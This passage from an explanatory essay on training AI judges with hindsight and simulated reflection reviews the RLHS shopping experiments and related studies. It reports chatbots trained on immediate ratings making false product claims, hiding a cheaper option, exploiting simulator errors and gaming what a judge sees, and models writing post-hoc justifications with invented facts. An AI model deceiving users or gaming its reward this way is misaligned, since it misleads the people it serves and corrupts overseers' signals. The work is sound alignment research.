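2. The customer decides. It reasons in writing and then picks a letter: buy A, buy B, buy C, or buy nothing.
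3. The world model supplies the outcome, such as whether the item has the required feature.
4. The customer compares two shops. It reads its conversation with each chatbot, now along with the outcome, and answers the question "Which store's service do you find more satisfactory?"
5. The researchers train the policy on these answers.

For the comparison condition, they leave out the third step and ask the same question.

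They trained policies in two ways. One was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training a policy against a reward model. The other, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model. Its loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

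This has the same form as the reward model's loss, but the score is replaced. The replacement is how much more likely the policy π is to write a response than its starting version, π_ref, was, multiplied by a constant β.

The simulated outcome affects which response counts as the winner, but both losses are then computed from only the prompt and the responses. The policy therefore has to learn which kinds of answer tend to turn out well, and users of the finished chatbot never see a simulation.

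This also takes less time than scoring every response directly, because Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes only for a fixed set of comparisons. Generating the full set took more than two days, and fine-tuning took one or two days.

The evaluator can receive more or less hindsight. With partial hindsight, the customer learns about the item it bought, as a real customer would. With oracle hindsight, it gets all the information, including what the other items would have offered.

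### What happened to the shoppers

The policies were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models from 2023 and 2024. For each one, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. They tested the trained models on 1,200 further scenarios. Each product had eight features and a price, and the chatbot sometimes had incomplete information, such as a listing that didn't specify the resolution.

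They measured satisfaction on a five-point scale, and separately calculated how well the customer had actually done. This true utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the item lacks the required feature. If the item has the feature and price doesn't matter, it is 1. If price does matter, it is

$$U = \frac{\text{price of the cheapest item with the feature}}{\text{price the customer paid}}$$

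A customer who pays $400 when a suitable item was available for $300 therefore scores 0.75. Buying nothing counts as neutral even when a suitable item was available, so a chatbot that discouraged every purchase would score 0.

Training Llama-2-7B with PPO on immediate feedback steadily raised satisfaction and lowered true utility. By the end, satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and true utility averaged −0.71, so at least 71% of the customers had bought something without the feature they needed. Most of those customers had given the chatbot five out of five. With partial hindsight, satisfaction stayed high and true utility rose to 0.18.

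The pattern held for Llama-3-8B and for DPO. Immediate feedback led to lower true utility under PPO than under DPO, and to a wider gap between utility and satisfaction. One likely reason is that PPO lets the policy keep trying new answers against the reward model, which gives it more chances to find claims that please. Partial hindsight narrowed the gap under both methods.

A true utility of 0.18 is still low, and a failure that Liang and colleagues report partly explains why. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them and cost $950 and $770. Option C costs $584, but its listing doesn't say whether it has them. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended A or C and pointed out that C was cheaper, so the customer bought C. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight wrongly said that only A met the requirement, so the customer bought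 A, for a utility of 770/950 = 0.81.

With partial hindsight, that customer has no reason to complain. The dishwasher arrives and its racks adjust, but the outcome includes no information about B, so the policy isn't penalized for hiding the better deal. Oracle hindsight would expose the omission, but a developer can provide it only if someone knows how every alternative would have turned out.

### Ratings from real people

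The researchers also recruited 200 people online and gave each of them a shopping scenario and a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Half interacted with a version of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and half with a version trained with DPO on partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the feature or the price, or decide immediately. They rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers then chose to keep or return the item, and the regret rate is the share who returned it.

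| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost identically, so a developer could not have used those ratings alone to tell which one served people better. Ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback had no detectable correlation with true utility, while ratings of the other chatbot did.

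The chatbot trained on immediate feedback gave false information in eight of the ten scenarios, and the one trained on hindsight did so in none. False claims therefore can't explain the 23% who returned items they had bought from the hindsight-trained chatbot. The set-up allowed people to decide to buy before asking about the feature, and some of those who returned items may have done so.

The study had 200 participants, but its effective sample is smaller. The researchers generated the chatbots' answers in advance, so the ten people assigned to a given chatbot and scenario reacted to much the same text, and there were only ten scenarios. The television purchases were also imaginary. Participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work, and "regret" meant returning a product that failed a requirement the researchers had given them. This is good evidence that people change their ratings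 when they learn a relevant fact, but weak evidence about what they come to regret in their own lives.

In a separate check on the simulated customer, 30 people compared two shops in each of ten scenarios. The majority's choice matched Llama-3.1-70B's every time, and the model's purchasing decisions matched people's with 95% accuracy. But ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 74%, and the majority vote doesn't show how divided people were. The participants also chose between the shops after talking to the chatbots and deciding what to buy, so the check tests the model's immediate preferences more directly than its judgments in hindsight.

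### Effects outside the shop

Liang and colleagues then tested the shopping models, without further training, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tend to draw out common falsehoods. Each question in the version they used had two options, one true and one false. Models trained on immediate feedback did worse than the original model, and models trained with partial hindsight did better. The trend was the same with PPO and DPO.

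In the conference version of *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) added two more advice settings, restaurant recommendations and online course advising. They also tested the models on HaluEval, which measures hallucination, and TrustLLM, which covers several aspects of trustworthiness. Models trained with hindsight again consistently outperformed the baselines, even though the researchers had fine-tuned each model on a single task.

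Surprisingly, lessons about televisions carry over to general knowledge. Perhaps rewarding a model for false product claims makes it more likely to assert falsehoods of any kind, and penalising such claims has the opposite effect. But these benchmarks measure truthfulness and related qualities, so a model could score well on all of them and still give advice that people would reject on reflection. For example, it could tell the user with $30,000 only true and encouraging things about her friend's cooking.

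### What must stay out of the simulator

The theory requires that the policy's claims not affect the world model's assumptions about the world. Liang and colleagues note that a developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. If the prompt includes the statement that option A has 8K, the world model may treat it as true and simulate a happy customer. The policy could then raise its reward with false claims, just as it could with immediate ratings.

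The world model still needs the customer's decision as input. In the shop this is easy, because the decision is one of four letters and can't include a sales pitch. It is harder in the savings case. The world model should receive something like "she invests the whole $30,000 in a friend's catering business", without the assurance that good things come to people who take chances. But if the simulated user describes her own decision, she may write that she is investing because the business is sound, which passes the policy's claim on to the world model.

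The simulator also needs some information from the response. If the cautious response suggests looking at the accounts, the simulator can't predict what follows unless it knows that she looked. A developer would need to add a step that turns each response into a neutral list of what the user does because of it. Liang and colleagues' experiments don't show how well a model could do that for open-ended advice.

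The evaluator, unlike the world model, reads the conversation. It rates the service using both the conversation and the outcome, so the policy can still affect its beliefs about anything the outcome leaves out, as with the overpriced dishwasher.

Even if the simulator is fully independent of the conversation, it can still be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that such errors do limited harm because the policy has no incentive to manipulate them, even when the outcomes come from the AI's own world model. They are right about manipulation, but an error that nobody manipulates can still change the verdict. The earlier estimate that the user would endorse the cautious response with probability 0.66 assumed a 60% chance that the business fails. If the simulated chance is 30%, the same calculation gives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48, which favors the encouraging response.

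The policy can also exploit the simulator's errors without influencing them, because it chooses which action to recommend. Suppose there are three ways to use the savings, each truly worth 0.5 to her, and the simulator values them at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 without seeing any of the conversation. A policy that maximises its reward will learn to recommend the third, and will receive a reward of 0.7 while she gets 0.5.

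This gets worse if the policy and the simulator share the same mistakes, as they may when developers build both from one model. Suppose a dietary supplement interacts badly with a common medicine, but the policy and the simulator both treat it as harmless. The policy recommends it, the simulated user takes it and feels fine, and the evaluator approves. Training has then made the bad advice more likely, even though the policy deceived no one, since its advice matched everything the model had learned. A simulator from a different developer would help only where its mistakes differ from the policy's.

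There is little room for errors of this kind in the marketplace, because a product list shows whether the television has 8K. There is more room when the simulator has to predict whether a catering business will survive a year. Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve as world models do. That is plausible for accuracy, but a more capable policy will presumably also be better at finding the recommendations that its simulator overrates.

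### What the comparison isolates

The experiment bears on whether a judge responds to more than the wording of its prompt. Both conditions used the same question about which shop was more satisfactory, with no mention of reflection, regret or the future. They differed only in what the simulated customer knew when it answered. The gap in true utility between −0.71 and 0.18 therefore can't come from a judge learning to favour cautious-sounding answers whenever a prompt contains the word "endorse".

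The satisfaction scale also suggests that a prompt's wording can't make up for missing facts. Its instructions reserve the lowest rating for chatbots that give misleading or incorrect information and the highest for clear and accurate ones. Yet the simulated customers gave top marks to a chatbot that misled most of them. Telling a judge to penalise falsehoods does little good if it can't tell which statements are false. An endorsement prompt has the same weakness wherever the verdict depends on facts the judge doesn't have.

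This makes the marketplace study strong evidence for training on informed endorsement. The customer learns a relevant fact, keeps the same values, and reaches a different verdict. It is less clear that simulating the consequences was what changed the verdict. A judge with the product list could have caught the false claim about 8K without simulating the purchase or what followed. To separate the effect of the simulation from the effect of the facts, researchers would need advice whose quality becomes clear only over time, and a condition in which the judge gets the facts but no simulated outcome.

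The study provides no evidence about deliberated endorsement. The prompt gives the customer an "absolute requirement" before the conversation starts, and nothing that happens afterward can change it. A real customer might get home with an ordinary television, find that she can't see the difference from her sofa, and conclude that she had cared about the wrong thing. The utility measure would still record that purchase as −1.

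Retrospective endorsement gets partial support, because the simulated customer judges after the outcome but reads about it without living through it. Unlike a real person's hindsight, simulation can reduce the effect of luck. For the user with the savings, a developer can sample many futures, ask the judge for a verdict in each, and average the verdicts to produce the label.

### Correcting a rating for mistaken beliefs

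A developer who already has immediate ratings might prefer to correct them. Such ratings can also be unreliable when the evaluator sees only part of what an assistant did. *When your AI deceives you* (Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can give the assistant an incentive to deceive. Liang and colleagues distinguish that case from their own problem, in which the evaluator mispredicts what will happen next.

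In both cases, the rating mixes what the person values with what she believes. If a developer knows her beliefs, the two can come apart again. Suppose a customer rates a recommended television 0.8 when she is 90% sure it has 8K, and −0.6 when she is only 20% sure. Writing u₁ for the value of a set with 8K and u₀ for one without, and treating each rating as an expected value, gives

$$0.9\,u_1 + 0.1\,u_0 = 0.8, \qquad 0.2\,u_1 + 0.8\,u_0 = -0.6$$

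The solution is u₁ = 1 and u₀ = −1. The developer can now rescore the first recommendation with the true specification. The set has no 8K, so the rating of 0.8 becomes −1.

This uses ratings that people actually gave, so nobody has to simulate a customer's reaction to the outcome. But the developer has to know what each customer believed when she rated, and few people report probabilities with their ratings. The ratings must also come from people with different beliefs. If a salesman makes every customer 90% sure, the ratings lack the information that the correction needs, because the two equations become identical and have infinitely many solutions. One solution is u₁ = 1 and u₀ = −1, but another is u₁ = 0.8 and u₀ = 0.8, which would describe someone who doesn't care about 8K at all.

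The developer also has to know the true specification to rescore anything. If they do, showing it to the evaluator and asking again is simpler than belief correction. Belief correction is most useful for old ratings, when the evaluator is no longer available to ask.

### Letting the judge see what actually happens

A developer can observe the consequences of some responses straight away, for example by running a program that the policy wrote. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent use websites and games that other models had built, clicking and typing for up to 30 steps. They then gave a judge the code and a record of what happened, including screenshots.

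They tested this on 6,858 pairs of websites. Real users had picked a favourite from each pair after spending one to ten minutes with them. With the code alone, Google's Gemini 3 Flash picked the user's favourite 65.6% of the time. Adding a screenshot raised this to 67.6%, and a full interaction record raised it to 69.1%. A reward model that Chi and colleagues trained on human preferences improved from 68.2% to about 70%. Interaction records helped even when the agent producing them clicked at random.

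OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, got no measurable benefit as a judge of these preferences. Chi and colleagues suspect that it is already good at judging from code and poor at using the images. If so, extra evidence about consequences may help less when a judge can infer the consequences itself or can't interpret the evidence. Both possibilities are relevant to hindsight simulation, which Liang and colleagues tested with an older judge that had no way to work out the missing fact.

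The benefit was clearer when the judge checked specific requirements. Chi and colleagues collected requirements from users' complaints about games, such as that the player must be able to stand on platforms. The strongest judge they tried, GPT 5.6 Sol, recognised 63.0% of the requirements a game failed when it saw only the code, and 71.1% when it could also play the game. On requirements the game met, it scored about the same either way (91.0% and 92.1%). Playing the game mainly helped the judge find failures it had missed in the code, much as seeing the outcome did in the television example.

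Qwen-3.5-9B was also trained using a reward model that is given only the interaction record, never the code. For comparison, the same model was trained on a reward from code alone. Sites from the interaction-trained model built successfully 88.5% of the time, against 81.3% for the code-trained model, and their code was 35.7% shorter. Among sites that built and rendered, the interaction-trained model's win rate was also 6.7 percentage points above the original model's. An automated judge made that last comparison, so it doesn't show that people preferred the sites or that they still liked them after a month.

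A real record avoids many of the problems of a simulated one. A broken button fails in the browser whatever the policy claims, and no simulator is needed to predict the result. The policy can still learn to make the first 30 clicks go well, because those are all the judge sees. The method is also limited to responses that someone can try out safely in minutes, which rules out the catering business. The users' votes in this study were also judgments made in the same session.

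### Regret as distance from the best answer

A different line of research uses the word "regret" for something that has little to do with a person looking back. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, start from the observation that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining where it will lead and what the writer could have done instead. They propose that a preference between two pieces of text indicates which is closer to the best possible continuation. In their method, RePO, the regret of writing step o after text q is

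$$\text{Reg}(q, o) = V^{*}(q) - Q^{\mu}(q, o)$$

V* is the value of the best continuation from q. Q^μ is the value of taking step o and then continuing as μ would, where μ is the model that produced the text. If V* is 1.0 and Q^μ is 0.7, the regret is 0.3.

Kim and colleagues show that this quantity splits into two parts:

$$\text{Reg}(q, o) = -\alpha\left(\log \frac{\pi^{*}(o \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)} - \bar{D}(\mu \,\|\, \pi^{*})\right)$$

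DPO uses the same log-ratio, where π* is the best policy and α is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. D̄ adds up how far μ strays from the best policy in the steps that follow. A good step therefore gets less credit if the model that wrote it tends to go wrong afterwards.

On Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, RePO reached a length-corrected win rate of 36.6% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, against 23.9% for DPO. On grade-school mathematics problems, it scored 80.5% to DPO's 77.3%. KTO, a rival method based on psychological research into how people weigh gains and losses, came close on AlpacaEval 2 (34.7%) and beat RePO on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, by 30.4% to 27.1%. The training data consisted of synthetic preferences and, for mathematics, pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. The results support RePO as a way to learn from comparisons, but they don't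 show whether it predicts what anyone would later regret.

The two senses of regret can give opposite results. The customer with the $950 dishwasher regrets nothing, but her purchase is worth 0.81 and the best one is worth 1, so her distance from the best is 0.19. Suppose the user with the savings checks the accounts, finds them healthy, and invests, and then a fire closes the kitchen. She may regret it for years. But if investing was the best choice given what anyone could have known, her regret in Kim and colleagues' sense is zero, because V* and Q^μ are averages over everything that might have happened.

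Kim and colleagues also treat the evaluator's expectations very differently from Liang and colleagues. RePO treats them as useful information, because a person who prefers an unfinished solution has probably noticed that it is likely to turn out well. RLHS treats them as the weak point, because the policy can shape them. Which view is right depends on where the expectations come from. A mathematics teacher reading half a proof can rely on her own knowledge of how such proofs go. The television customer knew only what the chatbot had told her, so a method that treated her optimism as a sign of quality would have rewarded the chatbot for lying.

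## Having the judge reason through the person's reflection

In the shopping experiments, a customer could change her mind about which shop had served her well, but not about what she wanted from a television. With deliberated endorsement, she can change her mind about both. To predict it, a judge has to estimate what a person would conclude after reflection, and one way to do this is to have the judge write out the person's reasoning.

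### Acting out the reflection

For the user with $30,000 in savings, a prompt could ask the judge to do four things:

1. Describe her situation and what she seems to care about.
2. Raise considerations for and against each response, in terms that would matter to her.
3. Revise the description wherever a consideration would change what she believes or wants.
4. Give the verdict she would then reach.

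The judge might start from her excitement, her wish to help her friend and her need for a safety net. It might then consider that, if she invested, she would worry about the money every time the two of them had dinner. It might conclude that she would stop treating the investment as a test of the friendship and look for a cheaper way to help. She would then endorse the cautious response, for a reason she hadn't mentioned in her message. A judge that gave only a verdict could reach the same one, but nobody could see what change of mind it had assumed.

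Each run gives only one possible course of reflection, so a developer could average the verdicts from several runs, as with simulated futures, but this takes a lot of compute. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) measured an average of 912 tokens of reasoning per moral question for DeepSeek-V3.1. At that length, ten runs for each of five million responses would take about 46 billion tokens, so developers would more likely use such a judge to label a fixed set of comparisons.

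Researchers have tested parts of this method separately, mostly for other purposes.

### Three things the reasoning could be

The judge's text reads like a person thinking, but it could be the model's own better judgment about which response is best, with her name attached. It could be a simulation of how this particular person would think. Or the model could have settled on a verdict at the start and be writing a justification for it. These possibilities predict different results if a developer changes the prompt:

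| The reasoning is | If her stated values change | If the judge must answer without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own better judgment | The verdict stays the same | The verdict may change |
| A simulation of her thinking | The verdict changes where those values matter | The verdict may change |
| A justification of a first guess | The verdict changes only if the first guess does | The verdict stays the same |

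Reading a judge's reasoning won't show whether the judge reasoned its way to the verdict or chose the verdict first. *Recon* (2026), which is about modelling individual users, includes a prompt that gives a model a person's actual reply and asks for the thoughts that led to it. The thoughts must be in the first person, draw on the person's beliefs and values, and read "as if the response has not been written yet". This is a sensible way to learn from known replies, but it relies on a model's ability to write natural-sounding thoughts leading to a reply it has already seen.

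Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a model's final answer could be predicted before it started reasoning. They asked five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families questions with two possible answers, and recorded each model's internal activity just before it began to reason. They calculated the average activity before "yes" answers and the average before "no" answers, then used the difference between the two to predict the final answer on new questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored at least 0.99 for questions about whether some behaviour was socially acceptable, and between 0.69 and 0.88 for logic puzzles.

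Reasoning also helped much more with the puzzles than with the social questions. It raised the larger Gemma model's accuracy on the puzzles from 65.4% to 89.6%, while its accuracy on the social questions fell slightly, from 89.8% to 88.6%. The models seem to have worked out the puzzles as they wrote, but mostly to have written up a first impression of the social behaviour. Questions about endorsement look more like the social questions than the puzzles.

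Most of the first impressions in Cox and colleagues' study were correct, but a judge whose first impression is wrong may invent facts to support it. When the researchers pushed a model's internal activity towards the wrong answer, it sometimes made up supporting facts, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. But the same intervention rarely changed the answers of a model built for longer reasoning, so the result may not apply to the judges developers would use now.

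Comparing the judge's verdicts with and without the reasoning is also harder to interpret than the table suggests. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers stayed the same mostly where the model already had a strong belief. It also reports that where the belief was weak, the reasoning more often misrepresented how the model reached its answer. An unchanged verdict may therefore mean only that the question was easy for the model.

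### Does reasoning help a model simulate someone?

The most detailed evidence comes from Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), who in *Synthetic Personalities* built "digital twins" of 500 people from a long-running German household survey. They put up to 766 facts and answers from each person into a model's prompt and had it predict that person's answers to 183 other questions. With everything in the prompt, having Qwen 3 reason before answering barely changed its accuracy (76.2% to 76.7%, with partial credit for near misses). But the correlation between predicted and real answers across people rose from 0.50 to 0.59, so reasoning helped the model tell people apart.

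Kinzinger and Hartmann's result is more relevant than most because it concerns real people, but it concerns their survey answers, not what they would conclude after reflection. The same model already scored 65–66% with no personal information, and a judge scoring a chatbot's advice usually has only one message to work from.

*OmniSimulator* (2026) is less encouraging. Several Qwen models simulated users from long histories of the users' behaviour, and turning on the models' built-in reasoning brought little or no consistent gain. The reasoning was often a generic justification or a shallow guess that didn't reconstruct the user's state of mind. The four-part prompt for the savings question is meant to avoid this by structuring the reasoning, but a judge can still fill in all four parts with generic material.

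A developer could instead reward reasoning when it helps to predict what a person really said. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) does this for ordinary conversation. Its method treats the reasoning, z, as a hidden step between the conversation x and the real reply y, and raises a lower bound on the probability of that reply. The standard bound of this kind is

$$\log \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z) \;\ge\; \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x, z)$$

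If one line of thought gives the real reply a probability of 0.4 and another gives it 0.1, training makes the first more common. Directly raising the probability of real replies actually improved the simulator, whereas rewarding it with a judge model's opinion led it to exploit the judge. The same method could train a simulator of reflection, but y would then have to be a verdict that someone reached after reflecting, and such verdicts are much harder to collect than replies.

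### What more thinking does to a model's opinions

If extra reasoning made models' judgments steadier, that would be one reason to use it in a judge. Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again!*, tested this on ten models with about 400 questions on 20 subjects, from free speech to sports. Each model answered directly, then after reasoning, and then after rereading its reasoning and reconsidering. They asked every question five times and scored how consistent the five answers were. Four answers of "agree" and one of "disagree", for instance, would score 0.8.

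Nine of the ten models were less reliable when they reconsidered than when they answered directly, and the tenth was unchanged. Llama 3.2 3B fell the most, from 0.92 to 0.82. Kour and colleagues suggest that reasoning exposes conflicts that a direct answer doesn't, and that the model resolves them differently from run to run. If a judge simulates a person's reflection, the spread between its runs may therefore come from the model's own inconsistency rather than from real uncertainty about the person.

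The effect of reasoning on the strength of opinions varied by model. GPT-4o's average distance from neutral rose from 0.45 to 0.64, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 0.79 to 0.69. Part of GPT-4o's change probably comes from refusals, which counted as neutral and became much rarer once it had to reason. Complete reversals were uncommon. Between reasoning and reconsidering, the share of answers that moved by at least half the scale ranged from almost none for GPT-4o to 8% for Llama 3.2 3B.

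Llama 3.3 70B first said that climate change would affect its life significantly, answering from a human point of view. On reconsidering, it noted that it is a digital assistant with no physical presence, and chose the option at the opposite end of the scale. A judge that switched to its own perspective halfway through would stop simulating the user just when it was supposed to be reflecting on her behalf. Granite 3.2 8B moved from strongly agreeing to disagreeing that the community's well-being matters more than the individual's. Its reason was that people's philosophies differ, which only justifies being less certain.

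Madur compared five newer models with reasoning switched off, or nearly off, and on. Across 100 moral scenarios, their verdicts changed in 1% to 9% of cases. Repeating a question in the same mode also changed the verdict on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, so some of the changes between modes are probably noise. The moral theory the models cited changed more often, in 9% to 19% of cases, which fits the idea that reasoning often supplies a new rationale for the same verdict. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed, reasoning raised the average number of model pairs that agreed from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, though with three samples per question this is only suggestive.

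Both experiments tested the models' own opinions, with no person's values in the prompt, so the results can't show that a model reflects as a particular person would. They do suggest that longer reasoning introduces more of the model's own tendencies. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) reports that more capable models shift towards reasoning about consequences in trolley problems when the groups at risk differ in size. A judge with that tendency may raise considerations that the user would never have thought of or would have dismissed.

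### Can a model skip to the end?

An endorsement prompt without written reasoning relies on the judge being able to predict where reflection would lead. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested whether models can predict where their own reflection would lead. They generated 750 ethical dilemmas with two options each and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most clearly. Each model gave its probabilities for the two options under three conditions. In the first it answered immediately, in the second it answered after step-by-step reasoning (averaged over ten runs), and in the third it predicted, without reasoning, what it would say after reasoning.

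To compare these, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities q predicts another, p:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

If the reasoned verdict is 0.8 to 0.2, an immediate answer of 0.5 to 0.5 diverges from it by 0.19, and a prediction of 0.7 to 0.3 diverges by 0.03. For OpenAI's GPT 5.2, the predictions were on average much closer to the reasoned verdicts than the immediate answers were. Across the study's four kinds of task, models also tended to predict themselves better than other models did.

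But a model can also improve its score on this measure by hedging. In the same example, an immediate answer split 0.05 to 0.95 has a divergence of 1.91, while an even split has a divergence of 0.19 and requires no foresight. A prompt that only made the model less confident could therefore appear to show self-knowledge. Naphade and colleagues' examination of Qwen3-32B suggests another explanation. The prediction prompt spread the model's attention more widely over the dilemma, and copying that attention pattern into an immediate answer reproduced 23.9% of the shift. The model may have been considering the dilemma more broadly without looking ahead.

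The finding is useful to developers because it suggests that asking for a reflective verdict can change a model's answer even when the model writes no reasoning. It is also worrying because the model was predicting itself. If a judge uses the same ability to predict the user with the savings, it may report what it would conclude after reflection instead of what the user would, and no one would see that it had done so.

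### Several models talking it over

People often reflect by talking to others, so a developer could have several models discuss what the user would conclude. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested whether discussion makes models more accurate on 202 forecasting questions with known answers. Each group consisted of either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or three copies of one of them. The models made separate forecasts, read one another's reasoning, and then revised their forecasts.

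When three different models had the same background information, revision reduced their error from 0.501 to 0.481 on a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. The p-value was 0.017, which would not be significant after correcting for the four comparisons the researchers made. Three copies of one model did slightly worse after revising, but the difference could be due to chance.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found a more consistent benefit with three different small models that exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds. The models estimated the number of disks in a jar, rated research papers, looked for sabotage by an AI agent, and forecast football results. In all four tasks, the group's consensus was more accurate than the average of its members' first answers. Discussion didn't help groups made up of copies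 of the same model, which were tested only on the jars and the papers. In three of the four tasks, one model working alone also beat the mixed group, though not always the same model.

A single judge that writes both sides of a person's inner argument is presumably more like the group of copies, because every consideration comes from the same training. Three matching verdicts after a discussion are also hardly independent, since in the sabotage task 417 of 447 private ratings after the discussion repeated the group's number.

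These experiments measure accuracy and don't study anyone's reflection. Discussion between different models could help a judge estimate the chance that the catering business fails. But a group of models can become more accurate about what the user would endorse only if that question has a definite answer, and whether it has one depends on which kind of reflection the developer has in mind.

### Choosing the reflection

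Suppose the judge gives each consideration a weight, with positive numbers in favour of investing. Her friend needs the help (+2), the money is most of her savings (−3), she could earn it back in a few years (+1), and she hasn't seen the accounts (−1). If she weighs all four, the total is −1 and she keeps her money. If she stops as soon as the total reaches 2 in either direction, the outcome depends on the order. She invests if she thinks of her friend first, but not if she thinks of her savings first. If she has time to consider only her friend's need and her future earnings, she invests. If she starts at +2 because she has already half promised, she invests even after weighing all four considerations.

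In real deliberation, one thought can change how much the next one matters, so the order is important even when she never stops early.

Philosophers have long debated which kind of reflection, if any, shows what is good for a person. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. For example, a woman who picked up a wish for status from her parents might find that it fades once she sees where it came from. Brandt's process uses only facts and logic, but it goes further than informed endorsement because it can remove desires.

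Peter Railton's version, in *Moral Realism* (1986), distinguishes the fully informed person from the one who acts. In his example, Lonnie, a traveller, feels ill and craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead. This distinction matters for how a developer words a prompt. A user who already knew about her friend's debts would not need advice to look at the accounts, but she would want her actual self to get that advice.

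David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that anyone could be informed in the way these views require. To compare two lives fairly, a person would need to know what each is like from the inside, and some lives include not knowing about the alternatives. Someone who has lived many other lives can't appreciate what it is like to have known only one small community. If she experiences the lives in turn, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each before starting the next, she still needs some way to compare them at the end. Sobel added that a vastly better informed self might see her actual life much as we would see our own after a severe brain injury, which would make that self a poor adviser.

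Connie Rosati made a related point in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Taking in all that information would change the person's character, and the change would depend on what she learned and in what order. The actual person could reasonably ask why the resulting person's preferences should have any authority over her.

A developer might try to avoid idealised selves by asking the judge for coherence. In reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls introduced in 1971, a person adjusts her principles and her judgments about cases until they no longer conflict. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have turned to simulations to study when different people's equilibria converge, so a developer can't assume they will. Wide reflective equilibrium also brings in background theories, and as *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence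 for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) points out, it isn't meant to provide anything like an algorithm for moral decisions, so a prompt has to supply the steps it leaves open.

Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), examines the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value. He argues that many ways of idealising her seem reasonable, that they may lead to different values, and that nothing obviously makes one of them correct. She can use her current values to choose between them, but then those values partly determine what the idealisation was meant to determine. Carlsmith still thinks she can learn a lot from imagining such versions of herself, but she has to decide which of them to trust. When a judge's verdict becomes a training label, the developer has made that decision for her and every other user.

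A good reply to much of this is that many everyday cases have the same result under any sensible procedure. Suppose a tenant asks whether her letter giving notice is ready to send. One response praises its tone, and the other points out that she has given three weeks' notice where her contract requires a month, so she would owe extra rent. As long as she doesn't want to lose money for nothing, she would endorse the second response whether she reflected for five minutes or a year, whether she talked to a friend or a lawyer, and whatever order she considered the facts in.

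The reply is right about cases like this, but an ordinary judge asked which response is "better" would almost certainly choose the second one too. Acting out the tenant's reflection therefore adds nothing there. It could help where the procedures agree and the answer depends on what the person wants. If a student says she has to pass a programming exam without help, most ways of reflecting would favour a hint over a finished solution, while a judge asked only which is better might prefer the complete code.

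Other cases do depend on the procedure. Suppose a woman has a job offer abroad while her father is becoming frail, and the judge is comparing a response that urges her to go with one that urges her to stay. If the judge gives her only the facts about salaries and the cost of care, it may conclude that she would go and pay for help. If it has her talk to her brothers first, it may conclude that she would stay. If it has her vividly imagine a year of each life, the result may depend on which she imagines first, since leaving might feel like a betrayal after a year of caring for him, and staying might seem like a waste after a year abroad.

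If these three procedures assign probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5 to the response that urges her to go, the average is 0.53. A reward model trained on that average would barely distinguish between the two responses, which seems right. But a developer who ran only the first procedure would have trained on 0.8 without seeing that the procedures disagree. Comparing the procedures would also show that the pair is a poor one, because a response that explained what she would give up with each choice, and suggested talking to her father before deciding, would probably do better than either response under all three procedures.

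## Collecting people's reflective judgments and training a model to predict them

A developer who doesn't trust simulated reflection can ask real people to take their time judging a set of responses, then train a model on their judgments to predict what people would conclude about new responses. The developer still has to choose how people reflect, but the training labels are judgments that people actually made, and the developer can hold some back to test the model.

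The drawback is cost, because a person can rate an answer in seconds but may need an hour to check it.

### Using quick judgments to predict slow ones

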